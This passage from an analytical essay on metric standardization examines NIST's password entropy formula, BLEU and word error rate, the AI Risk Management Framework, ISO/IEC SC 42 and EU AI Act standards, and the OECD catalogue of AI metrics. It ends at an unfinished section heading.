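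Agencies and developers limited the damage by ignoring some of the standards, even mandatory ones. Choi argues that the standards still did harm, because their rigidity pushed the government toward buying commercial products instead of writing its own software. But those products offered more features for less money, so agencies might have switched anyway. In 1995 Congress told agencies to rely on standards from voluntary bodies, and NIST withdrew most of its FIPS. Nine were still in force when Choi counted them, six of them about cryptography.

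Choi attributes the success of the encryption standards to their narrow scope. An encryption algorithm does one job, so experts can compare candidates on strength and speed, and NIST can check whether a product implements the winner correctly. The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 remained popular for two decades. NIST chose its successor in an open competition and published it in 2001, and it too was widely adopted. But NIST could be slow to correct even these standards. In 2006 it approved a random-number generator that outside researchers soon suspected of containing a back door for the National Security Agency. NIST did not advise against using the generator until 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents that supported the suspicion.

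### Password strength

In 2004 NIST published Special Publication 800-63, a guideline on how federal agencies should verify users' identities online. Agencies needed some way to compare password rules, so NIST gave them a formula for estimating entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. A password earned:

- 4 bits for its first character
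- 2 bits for each of the next seven characters
- 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that
- 6 more bits if the system had a composition rule that required capital letters and non-letters

Under this formula, an eight-character password had 18 bits of entropy, or 24 with the composition rule, so the rule appeared to make guessing 64 times as hard. NIST had little data on the passwords people choose, so it adapted the figures from Claude Shannon's work in the 1950s on how well people can predict the next letter of English text. It offered the result as an approximation. This is a clear case of premature standardization as defined here, because nobody had checked the estimate against attacks on real passwords.

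The data became available when hackers published stolen passwords. In the 2010 conference paper *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues modeled how well the cracking techniques of the time worked against sets of passwords from several websites, the largest of which held more than 32 million. In a blog post about the work, *CCS Paper Part 2 Password Entropy*, Weir (2010) explained that even a perfect calculation of entropy would not show how well a set of passwords would withstand cracking. Defenders need to know the probability of each password, because attackers try the most likely ones first.

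Suppose that 10% of a site's users pick the same password and the rest pick at random from $2^{30}$ (about a billion) possibilities. The entropy is about 27.5 bits, which sounds strong, but an attacker who tries the popular password first gets into one account in ten.

The composition rules had a related weakness. Many people who must include a capital letter and a symbol put the capital first and the symbol last. NIST's formula would give "Password1!" 27 bits, as if it were one of 134 million equally likely passwords, but any competent attacker would try it early. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is causal Goodhart, because a capital letter may be a sign of an unusual password only when the user adds it without being required to.

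In 2017, NIST reversed its guidance, replacing the entropy estimate with a simpler approach centered on length and advising against composition rules. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) turned that advice into a requirement by changing the 2017 edition's "should not" to "shall not", according to a summary by the website Rolling Thunder Security. The 2025 edition also raised the minimum length for a password used without any second check from 8 characters to 15.

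The first correction came 13 years after the estimate and seven years after the test by Weir and colleagues. The outright ban took another eight years. The harm NIST did in the meantime is harder to establish. Rolling Thunder Security describes composition rules and forced password changes every 90 days as a long tradition, so many organizations might have kept them without NIST's encouragement. The rules may also have had benefits that cracking tests don't measure. One reader of Schneier's (2024) *NIST Recommends Some Common-Sense Password Rules*, which discussed a draft of the ban, asked whether mixed characters make it harder to steal a password by watching someone type it.

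### The BLEU score

A developer may want to test a translation system after every small change, but human judges are slow and expensive. In 2002, researchers at IBM proposed BLEU, a score that a computer can calculate in seconds by comparing the system's output with an existing good human translation, called the reference.

To calculate BLEU, one finds what share of the words in the machine's output also appear in the reference. One then does the same for every sequence of two, three and four words. If these four shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the usual form of the score is

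$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $BP$ is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ if it is shorter, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference.

Suppose the reference translation is "The talks between the two countries will resume in Geneva on Monday." One system writes "nations" for "countries" and "restart" for "resume" but otherwise matches it. Another system's only change is to insert "not" after "will".

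| Output | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nations" and "restart" | 10 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 0.55 |
| "will not resume" | 12 of 13 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 0.76 |

The second system's translation means the opposite of the reference but gets the better score. The problem is less severe in practice, because researchers add up the matches over a whole test set and some errors cancel. NIST's 2005 test also had four references for each sentence, which allowed for more synonyms.

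NIST had reasonable evidence when it adopted BLEU for its annual translation evaluations. BLEU's inventors had found that it agreed with human judges about five Chinese-to-English systems. *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003), a Microsoft study, compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations. The scores closely followed the human judgments as long as the test data stayed the same or the sample was large enough. NIST also kept human judges in its evaluations as a check. It did not require anyone to use BLEU, though NIST (2005) described the evaluations as an important contribution to the direction of research.

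*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reported that the Arabic-to-English entry human judges ranked first in NIST's 2005 evaluation came only sixth by BLEU. To produce that entry, English speakers who did not need to know Arabic chose among phrases the machine suggested and edited the result. The other six entries analyzed were fully automatic, used similar statistical methods and had learned from the same translated texts. Most of their developers had also tuned them to maximize BLEU.

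Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning each system conveyed. With the unusual entry included, the figure fell to 14%. BLEU was therefore useful for detecting small differences between similar systems, but unreliable for assessing a different kind of system.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also tested Systran, which translated using hand-written rules, to see whether this happened without human editing. They trained a statistical system on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The researchers also found that BLEU scores depend little on word order. For one sentence from the NIST test, with 18 tokens counting punctuation, at least 40,320 arrangements would score no worse than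 the original.

Researchers kept using BLEU despite all this. According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers assess computer-written text, by 2010 people expected any translation paper to use it. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers published from 2010 to 2020 and found BLEU in 98.8% of them. Three quarters used no other metric and no human judges, and that share rose to 82% in the last two years of the period. Meanwhile, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at the main conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

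Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers stayed with BLEU so that they could compare their scores with earlier ones, which is the motive in Farrell and Saloner's model of excess inertia. Peer reviewers added pressure. One was "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported a rival metric but not BLEU. Yet many of the scores weren't comparable. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier work, often without checking that everyone had prepared the text in the same way. When Marie and colleagues changed only the treatment of capitals, punctuation and word boundaries in one system's Japanese-to-English output, its score moved from 25.5 to 27.8 on BLEU's 100-point scale, a difference that many papers would have presented as progress.

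Translation researchers were still using BLEU, and a weak way of calculating it, in the 2020s. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, checked 345 papers from 2020 to 2023 and again found BLEU in 98.8%, although they had located some of the papers by searching titles for "BLEU". Only 10% used COMET, a newer neural metric. COMET's correlation with human ratings of 2023 systems in eight language pairs was 0.93, while BLEU's was about zero. BLEU's correlation rose to 0.73 when Cavalin and colleagues scored each sentence separately and averaged the results, but only one of the 345 papers had calculated it that way.

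Some of this loyalty to BLEU was reasonable. Cavalin and colleagues point out that COMET and similar metrics cover only about a hundred languages, while BLEU needs only a reference translation. Marie and colleagues also accept that BLEU is valid when researchers use it properly.

Practice has begun to change. In 2022, 17 years after NIST's mismatch, the findings of an annual comparison of metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had "Stop using BLEU" in their title. WMT bases its official rankings of translation systems on human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators did this work. WMT appears to have used human evaluation again in 2026, judging by the title of that year's findings, "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale", as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on new translation models.

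*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that rankings based on newer automatic metrics may favor systems that generate many translations and output the one a metric rates highest. BLEU is still used alongside these metrics. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes it as the main metric in virtually all translation papers "until recently" and still uses it. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) counts a translation as usable partly by whether its BLEU score is at least 30, though it includes a small human check of that threshold.

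BLEU is the strongest example of lock-in in NIST's record, because its weakness was public by a known date and newcomers kept adopting it afterward. NIST's share of the responsibility is less clear, since it gave BLEU prominence but reviewers and researchers enforced its use. Researchers in the neighboring field of natural language generation, who build systems that write text from data, could have used the same metric but insisted on human evaluation, citing studies that showed automatic metrics were unreliable for their work.

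### Word error rate

From the late 1980s NIST also ran evaluations of speech recognition, largely for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Laboratories transcribed the same unseen recordings, and NIST compared each result with a human transcript. The score was the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words in the human transcript.

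This metric counts every error equally, however serious. Suppose a doctor says "The patient is not allergic to penicillin." One system drops "not" and another writes "a patient" for "the patient". Each has made one error in seven words, an error rate of 14%, but only the first error could endanger the patient's life. NIST might have waited a very long time for a metric that weighed errors by their importance, since importance depends on who is reading the transcript and why.

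Word error rate was nevertheless good enough, mainly because speech usually has one correct transcript, so a system that moves closer to it is nearly always a better recognizer, whichever method it uses. Callison-Burch and colleagues contrast speech with translation, where word choice and order can legitimately vary. A translation may therefore move closer to the reference just by using the same synonyms. For the same reason, word error rate kept its meaning as systems improved and their designs changed, whereas BLEU became less informative when NIST compared different kinds of system.

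NIST also kept the same metric while changing the test. The first recordings were of people reading prepared sentences, and later ones were of news broadcasts, telephone conversations and meetings. New recordings made it hard for systems to do well by memorizing answers, and harder ones left room for improvement. The common score let DARPA and the laboratories see which ideas worked. This supports the view that an imperfect metric can help a field if people agree on it early. But speech recognition also benefited from faster computers and far more training data, so it is hard to tell how much NIST's evaluations contributed.

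### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST took a different approach to AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is voluntary and sets no metric or pass mark. In it, NIST asks organizations to govern (set up policies and documentation), map (identify a system's risks), measure those risks and manage them. Organizations may measure risks with quantitative, qualitative or other techniques. NIST says that people must use their own judgment to choose both the metrics and the threshold values. The framework lists seven broad characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, fairness and privacy, and organizations decide how to trade one off against another.

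Choi thinks this leaves too little. Almost no answer counts as wrong, so a company can say it has adopted the framework without changing anything it does. The same is true of NIST's 2014 Cybersecurity Framework, in which companies set their own targets and place themselves in one of four tiers. Choi notes that the tier numbers have no established connection to the likelihood of a breach. That matters because lawmakers have started to rely on such documents. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business can defend itself against a data breach lawsuit by showing that it reasonably conformed to a recognized framework such as NIST's.

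Choi argues that NIST has held back from firm rules because it knows from its experience with FIPS that experts do not agree on how to measure software quality, and it doesn't want to repeat that failure. The usual explanation is that NIST is deliberately waiting, since firm rules could stifle a young technology, and a framework that everyone can join may create a community on which NIST can later place stricter demands. Choi finds this incomplete because NIST has studied software for more than half a century and AI for more than three decades, and it has not used revisions of the Cybersecurity Framework to add objective metrics.

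This explanation partly justifies NIST's caution. If experts do not agree, a metric in the framework would have been premature, and BLEU and the password estimate show how long such a metric can last. Choi also cites the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who warns that standards based on measured performance can miss the policy's real goal, narrow people's attention and invite gaming. The drawback is that two developers can both follow the framework on fairness and still publish scores that nobody can compare. Avoiding metrics also does not guarantee that effort goes to the right place, since critics of an earlier NIST approach to federal security complained that agencies treated it as a "paperwork drill".

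Choi is more hopeful about standards for AI than for other software, arguing that AI methods, like cryptography, are highly mathematical and so suit metrics that people can validate objectively. This is the weakest part of the argument. By Choi's own account, encryption was easy to standardize because an algorithm performs one narrow function, whereas a language model performs thousands, and its mathematics does not determine what counts as an honest answer. Checking whether organizations that follow NIST's framework have fewer failures would provide better evidence. In 2023 NIST left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, though it added guidance on testing AI systems in 2025 and 2026.

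### What case histories can show

BLEU's history shows that a research field can keep a metric for more than a decade after a prominent failure, even when better metrics are available and no law prevents a switch. A single case is not enough to determine how often this happens, or what the field would have used if NIST had chosen differently.

The choice of cases can also mislead. Suppose NIST had standardized 100 metrics, 50 of them before the science was ready, and one in ten failed in each half. A writer looking for premature metrics that failed would find five, and might conclude that acting early is dangerous. To see that the later metrics failed just as often, the writer would also have to count the early metrics that worked and the later ones that failed.

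Successes are easy to overlook because few people write about a standard that causes no trouble. Choi mentions several from NIST's early years, including data recording formats, geographic codes and ASCII, the code that represents letters as numbers. Failures can also be hard to recognize. NIST has withdrawn nearly all of its early FIPS, but a standard for punched cards may have worked well until people stopped using the cards.

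BLEU and word error rate make a better comparison than most, because NIST used both in evaluations for the same military agency, some of them in the same years. The comparison suggests that the number of acceptable answers matters more than whether experts object to a metric. However, one pair is weak evidence for a general rule, and translation was arguably the harder problem. A researcher could learn more by recording, for every FIPS that NIST issued by 1986, how much evidence supported it at the time and why NIST withdrew it.

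## ISO/IEC SC 42 and the European standards for the AI Act

Unlike NIST, which kept metrics out of its AI framework, SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI, has put them into several documents. Europe has adopted some of these documents while preparing to enforce the AI Act. In most of SC 42's documents, the developer chooses the metric and decides what score is good enough. SC 42 therefore faces two complaints that are hard to reconcile: that it fixed metrics before the science was ready, and that its standards are too vague to test anyone against.

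### Who writes the documents, and how long it takes

The members of SC 42 are countries, and each takes part through its national standards body. These bodies also nominate the experts who draft the standards, some of whom work for technology companies. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 countries as participating members, which vote, and 16 as observers. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and the chair is also American. In 2024 people from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China led the five main working groups, according to the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

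Some outside organizations have liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts but not vote. ISO's list includes the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks.

A project begins with a vote on a proposal. According to BIS, India's standards body, if most members approve the proposal, a working group writes a first draft, and all member countries then comment on later drafts through national committees. In October 2019 SC 42 agreed to hold such votes on two of the documents discussed below. ISO and IEC published the one on measuring classification three years later and the one on proving robustness ten months after that. A project on explainability that went to a vote after October 2020 was still a committee draft in June 2024.

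These times are close to the three to five years that NIST once needed for a programming-language standard. The classification document came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. It covers models that sort items into classes, not models that generate text.

### What the documents say about metrics

In the table, TR means a technical report and TS a technical specification. The other numbers belong to full standards.

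| Document | Status | What it does with metrics | Example of its contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24027, bias | Published November 2021 | Describes several | Demographic parity |
| TR 24029-1, overview of robustness | Published March 2021 | Describes several | Loss of accuracy when inputs change |
| 24029-2, formal methods for robustness | Published August 2023 | Sets out methods of proof | Proof that specified input changes leave the output unchanged |
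| 24029-3, statistical methods for robustness | Draft; voting had closed by June 2026 | Requires a metric and usually a threshold, which the developer chooses | Share of tests failed after adding typos |
| TS 4213, classification | Published October 2022; a full standard will replace it | Defines many and sets rules for test data | F1 score |
| 25059, quality | Published 2023; under revision in June 2024 | Describes qualities to measure | Robustness, as part of reliability |
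| TS 12791, treating bias | Late draft in June 2024 | Deals with reducing bias | Bias in classification and regression models |
| TS 6254, explainability | Committee draft in June 2024 | Describes techniques | Estimates of how much each input influenced an output |
| 42119 series, testing | Related projects at an early stage in June 2024 | Deals with test methods | Combining quality evaluation, formal proof and simulation |

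ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) covers four named fairness metrics and some others. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal true positive rates, predictive equality requires equal false positive rates, and equalized odds requires both. ISO/IEC declined to define fairness because it considered fairness too dependent on social and ethical context. It advised organizations to be open about their priorities so they can select the right metrics. That seems a sensible way to treat metrics that conflict.

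Even two lenders who both report "equality of opportunity" could be measuring different things, because the metric depends on which prediction counts as positive. The loan model described earlier catches 80% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies the metric if a predicted default is the positive result. If a predicted repayment is the positive result instead, the rates to compare are the shares of reliable payers whom the model clears. Those are 80% and 95%, so the same model fails.

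TS 4213, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), contains formulas for accuracy, precision, recall and many other scores. One is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of wrong flags and $FN$ the number of cases the model missed. ISO/IEC leaves the choice of metric to the user, because it depends on the use case, but warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. If only 5% of applicants default, a model that never flags anyone is 95% accurate and has an F1 score of zero.

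The firm requirements in TS 4213 are about how to run the test. Anyone comparing models must use the same test data for all of them. No test item may also appear in the training data, and developers must not use information from the test set when they adjust a model's settings. These rules make it harder to inflate a score by training on the answers. Committees can safely standardize them early because they apply whichever metric turns out to be best. In May 2026 ISO/IEC registered a draft of TS 4213's replacement, a full standard called *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, which covers three more kinds of task.

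### How the draft robustness standard works

The robustness series applies only to neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), gives background on existing methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to select and apply formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically that a network has some property. These proofs often concern norm-bounded robustness, which means that the network stays accurate when its input changes by no more than a fixed mathematical distance.

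The third part comes closest to requiring a score. Under the December 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025), developers first specify what the system should withstand and which metrics they will use. They must normally set a threshold before the test and justify it in writing. They then measure how far performance drops under each kind of disturbance and under meaningful combinations. After release, they must repeat the assessment regularly on data from actual use, more often if the risk is high.

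Suppose a speech recognizer gets 92% of words right in a quiet room and 84% with people talking in the background, a drop of 8 points. A developer who had set a limit of 10 points could call the system robust to background speech, while a rival with an identical system and a limit of 5 points could not. Both would have followed the draft if they set their limits in advance and justified them, so a buyer would learn little from a product's conformity to the standard without knowing the limit.

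Some of the measures in the draft are doubtful. For example, ISO/IEC suggests that a model is more robust if its predictions have lower entropy, meaning the model is more confident in them. But neural networks can be confidently wrong, especially on unusual inputs, so training a model to have low entropy might make it more confident without making it more robust. ISO/IEC is more careful with two other methods, one that estimates how small a change would alter a decision and one that measures the curvature of the model's output. It advises using both only to compare models and never as an absolute measure of robustness.

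The draft requires developers to measure performance with metrics suited to the task, which for classification means metrics "as described in" TS 4213. If members approve this wording, a list of metrics in a technical specification will become part of a requirement in a full standard without another vote on the metrics' merits.

### Quality, explanation and testing

Standard 25059 extends ISO/IEC's general model of software quality to AI, and it excludes little. *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* (Trenta, 2024), a workshop paper, argues that developers can express any measure in ISO/IEC's format, even one they made up. Trenta checked three existing schemes, including HELM, a Stanford test suite with 57 measures for language models, and Papers with Code, a website that collected results from thousands of tasks. All three complied, although nobody had designed HELM to do so.

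An organization can also combine its measures into an overall score, which Trenta writes as

$$Q = \sum_i W_i \sum_j \frac{M_{ij}}{B_{ij}}$$

where $W_i$ is the weight given to quality $i$, $M_{ij}$ is a measurement of it and $B_{ij}$ is the best known value of that measurement. Suppose system A matches the best known accuracy and reaches 75% of the best known robustness, while system B reaches 90% and 100%. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for robustness, A wins by 0.95 to 0.92. With equal weights B wins by 0.95 to 0.875. The organization can use the score to track its own product, but whoever sets the weights can also decide which product looks better. Trenta likewise considers benchmarking practical within one organization and difficult between products.

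The third scheme, a 2020 recommendation on AI processors from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, does set a number. It specifies an image-recognition model, a dataset and a target accuracy of 74.9%. Trenta found no other standard that gives both a test and a target in such detail. A fixed number makes sense here because the model is well known and the test is of the chip. As with encryption, the task is narrow enough for experts to agree on what counts as success.

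The remaining documents are less about scores. TS 12791 covers ways to treat bias once a developer has found it. By June 2024 it had reached the second version of its final draft. For explainability, the draft robustness standard refers readers to TS 6254 for techniques that estimate how much each part of an input affected the output. ISO/IEC cautions there that people must interpret these estimates subjectively and that the results may not carry over from one input to another. NIST puts explainability in its bottom tier for readiness, so a slow technical specification is roughly what its plan would recommend. Trenta reports that a draft on verification and validation would require developers to combine quality evaluation with formal proof and simulation where these are feasible. This requirement covers method and leaves the metrics to other documents.

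### Did SC 42 fix metrics too early?

NIST counted SC 42's projects in June 2024 and found that 3 of the 28 published ones focused on measurement, along with 4 of the 33 in progress. These seven covered classification, neural network robustness, data quality, language processing and quality benchmarking. Most of the committee's other work was on concepts and management. None of the projects covered measuring the effects of deployed systems on society.

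By NIST's count, only about a ninth of SC 42's projects concern measurement, which makes it hard to sustain the simple charge that the committee rushed to standardize metrics. The metrics it did publish are mostly old and well understood, like precision and recall, or appear in technical reports, which cannot recommend them. NIST's count understates the number of published metrics because its list of measurement topics omits bias, although TR 24027 has a whole chapter on fairness metrics. The count is also out of date, since iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, a page from a standards distributor, gives a later total of 45 published documents.

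The criticism that SC 42's measurement work leaves out important properties is better supported. Its work on the societal side of AI includes an overview of ethical concerns and a standard for impact assessment, but these give organizations topics to consider or a process to follow, not a way to measure societal effects. On alignment-relevant properties, SC 42 published a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems in 2024 and has a project on human oversight, but NIST counted neither as measurement.

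The draft robustness standard contains one test relevant to whether an AI agent stays within limits. Developers can check whether an agent acting over many steps could reach states they defined in advance, such as a robot being in a forbidden area. ISO/IEC warns that sampling can miss some routes to those states and says to use it only when the range of possible outputs is small. An agent that writes code and sends messages has an enormous range of outputs, so the test would be of little use for the systems that raise the most concern.

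None of this shows that metrics for bias or robustness crowded out work on societal effects or alignment. NIST's count is from a single date and has no comparison group. SC 42 might not have addressed societal effects or alignment anyway, because they are harder to measure.

The documents' wording is fairly good evidence of what SC 42 was willing to require. The committee deliberately left the choice of metric open and explained why in the bias report. It is often less clear why a particular threshold is missing, because the published text would look the same under different explanations. Members may have thought the science too weak to support a threshold, or they may have been unable to agree on one because they had different products to protect.

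Readers can learn even less from the documents about their effects. Developers might choose carefully from the lists, or they might all report accuracy because it comes first and is easy to calculate. Auditors could also settle on a number without a committee vote. If most of them accepted a 10-point drop in performance, that figure would be as fixed in practice as BLEU became in translation research. To find out, researchers would have to compare what developers measured before and after a document appeared, preferably using the internal records that developers keep for auditors. A smaller obstacle for outsiders is that most standards are under copyright, and ISO charges 67 Swiss francs for the draft of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*.

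### From Article 15 to European standards

A vague standard matters more when a law relies on it. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, but the Act does not name a metric or set a minimum score. It acknowledges that methods of measurement are still lacking and requires the European Commission to encourage their development.

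Standards are supposed to supply the detail for the AI Act. In May 2023 CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, accepted a request from the Commission to write them. NIST lists ten subjects in the request, including accuracy, robustness, data quality, human oversight and risk management. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications with procedures for testing. Where a standard cannot cover every use, it should at least offer developers a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

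JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, prepares the European standards for the AI Act. It writes some documents itself and adopts others from ISO and IEC. In 2023 it adopted TR 24027 and the overview of robustness, TR 24029-1. This made them European documents but did not give them legal force, since a technical report has no requirements for a developer to meet. JTC 21's own projects include a framework for trustworthy AI, which covers robustness among other properties, and separate documents on evaluating computer vision and language processing.

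These projects fell behind schedule. The original deadline was April 30, 2025, and as of June 2024 JTC 21 had published nothing of its own. By late 2025 it had published 15 documents, including adoptions, and had 25 activities under way. Tamponi and colleagues reported that JTC 21 expected to finish in early 2026.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems while the standards were still unfinished. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. The 2026 regulation that amended the Act moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

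The delay slightly eases the concern about premature standardization, because legislators gave the committees more time when they could have written a stopgap robustness score into the law. But they were waiting for finished standards, not for research, so JTC 21 could use the extra months to complete its drafts without anyone checking whether the tests in them predict failures in use.

### Must robustness standards depend on context?

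Tamponi and colleagues argue that a single robustness standard for all AI cannot work, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. An evaluator must first decide which aspect of performance should stay stable. For a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children, this would be precision in selecting safe videos, because blocking some harmless ones is better than letting a harmful one through. A shop that uses AI to spot shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept false alarms. The evaluator must then decide what the system should be robust to, which depends on its use, its data and the type of model.

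Their main example compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. The first tested a detector of kidney cancer against six kinds of deliberate attack on the images, each at three strengths. The second trained a detector of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and also tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies compared the same metric before and after the change, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives. But a hospital could not use a good score against attacks to judge whether the model works on a new population of patients.

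The example supports the claim that a metric means little until someone specifies the test. It is weaker evidence that each system needs only its own kind of test. The researchers chose what to study, and a hospital might want to know how either system handles both attacks and new patients. The kidney cancer group also trained and tested on images from different sources. A general standard could require every medical imaging developer to run both tests, which might remove some of the variation that Tamponi and colleagues attribute to context.

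The proposed solution is to keep general standards for terms and principles and add standards for particular sectors. The European standards organizations would also maintain a collection of recommended tests, to which developers could propose additions. This would help with benchmarks that go out of date within months. But developers could also propose tests that their own systems pass easily, so the collection's value would depend on who checked the proposals.

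Others want more uniformity. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that the Act has no quantifiable fairness metrics and predict that the resulting legal risk will deter investment, though they offer no evidence that it has. They propose that companies audit themselves each year and publish the results on a common dashboard, with demographic parity and equalized odds among the metrics. In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue that evaluators will assess fairness inconsistently if regulators demand an assessment without specifying a method. They cite a 2023 Indian standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems as an example of a more complete approach.

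Uniform reporting would have a drawback. The seven characteristics that Teodorescu and colleagues want to protect, such as race, sex and age, can be combined in $2^7 - 1 = 127$ ways, and each combination contains many groups. (They give the figure as 5,040, but that is the number of ways to order the seven.) With so many comparisons, some gaps would appear by chance, and a company could draw attention to the flattering ones.

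The two positions are closer than they seem. Tamponi and colleagues also dislike vague standards, and warn that general ones may become "operationally meaningless" and encourage superficial compliance. Teodorescu and colleagues let users choose the fairness criteria that suit an application and do not set a pass mark. The two groups mainly disagree about how much can be the same for every sector. Formulas, rules for test data and report formats can probably be shared. Thresholds are harder to share, because a drop in accuracy that is a nuisance in a video filter could be dangerous in a hospital.

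Auditors can at least partly test compliance with a flexible standard. Under the draft on statistical methods, an auditor could fail a developer who set the threshold after seeing the results, or who expected background noise and never tested for it. The auditor would have much less basis for rejecting a 10-point limit just because a competitor had chosen 5. Sector committees could narrow the range of acceptable limits, but to do it well they would need studies of how often a drop of a given size leads to harm.

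## The OECD catalogue: how entries get in and what an audit found

The OECD's online *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* collects ways to put the 2019 OECD AI Principles into practice. Unlike SC 42's documents, its entries don't go through a vote. The tools include software, guidelines, standards and staff training. Metrics have their own section, and many are formulas.

The OECD took most of the catalogue's categories from its 2021 report *Tools for trustworthy AI*. The catalogue's partners include NIST, the European Commission, Partnership on AI (a group that large technology companies founded in 2016), and bodies representing businesses, trade unions and civil society.

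### How an entry gets in

To submit a metric, a person fills in a form with a description and at least one link. OECD staff then review the submission. The link can be to a paper, a code repository or just a website, so people can submit metrics that nobody has validated.

The OECD adds other metrics automatically. It has drawn them from the research website Papers with Code, identifying metrics in AI papers and publishing them in the catalogue. It uses ChatGPT to fill in some of the labels, such as which OECD principle a metric serves. The OECD also uses ChatGPT to label software tools and says those labels are then reviewed, but it mentions no review in its account of the metrics.

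Partners also supply entries. The AI Standards Hub, a British project, adds published AI standards, as Khullar explained in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. The catalogue can therefore list a standard that took years of committee votes alongside a product that a company submitted itself.

For software, the OECD also searches GitHub, where developers share code, and takes only popular projects. It judges popularity by stars, which work like bookmarks, and forks, which are copies that other developers make. The OECD gives the cutoff as the 99th percentile in one paragraph and the 90th in another. Out of 2,000 fairness projects, the 99th percentile would admit 20 and the 90th would admit 200.

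Either cutoff favors established projects, because stars and forks build up over years. A listing may then bring a project more users and stars, like the urn in David's account of QWERTY. The OECD applies the 90th-percentile cutoff separately for each AI principle, so projects on a crowded subject cannot completely displace those on a small one. But 2,000 fairness projects would still produce 200 entries, while 50 projects on a neglected subject would produce five.

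Popularity is some evidence of quality, since a project with many users is more likely to have had its bugs found. It is weaker evidence that people use a metric for the right purpose. *Common fairness metrics*, by the developers of the free fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns that "common usage does not imply correct usage" and gives the example of the four-fifths rule, the US hiring guideline that compares groups' selection rates.

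The OECD asks organizations to update their entries twice a year and says it removes any entry that goes two years without an update. As written, this is much stricter than ISO/IEC's review rules. But removal depends on whether anyone maintains the entry, so a flawed metric can stay if its supporters keep updating it, and a sound formula might be removed because it needs no changes.

### What happened when Papers with Code closed

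Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it on July 24–25, 2025, according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, which offers a replacement. Meta also stopped maintaining the interface that let other software request the site's data. Coursera notes that the existing data is still public, so the OECD could keep extracting metrics from old papers but would need another source for new ones.

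A year later, in July 2026, the OECD still named Papers with Code as its source of new metrics. In June, in a Hacker News post titled *Reviving Papers with Code*, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face had announced an attempt to revive the site. The OECD has not said whether it will use the new version.

The OECD added tools to the catalogue as recently as August 27, 2026, and people can still submit metrics by hand. But if nothing has replaced the automatic route, the catalogue will tend to miss metrics published after mid-2025 unless somebody submits them. A list can therefore become outdated because it lost a data source, as well as because a committee is reluctant to change it.

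### Vetted or not?

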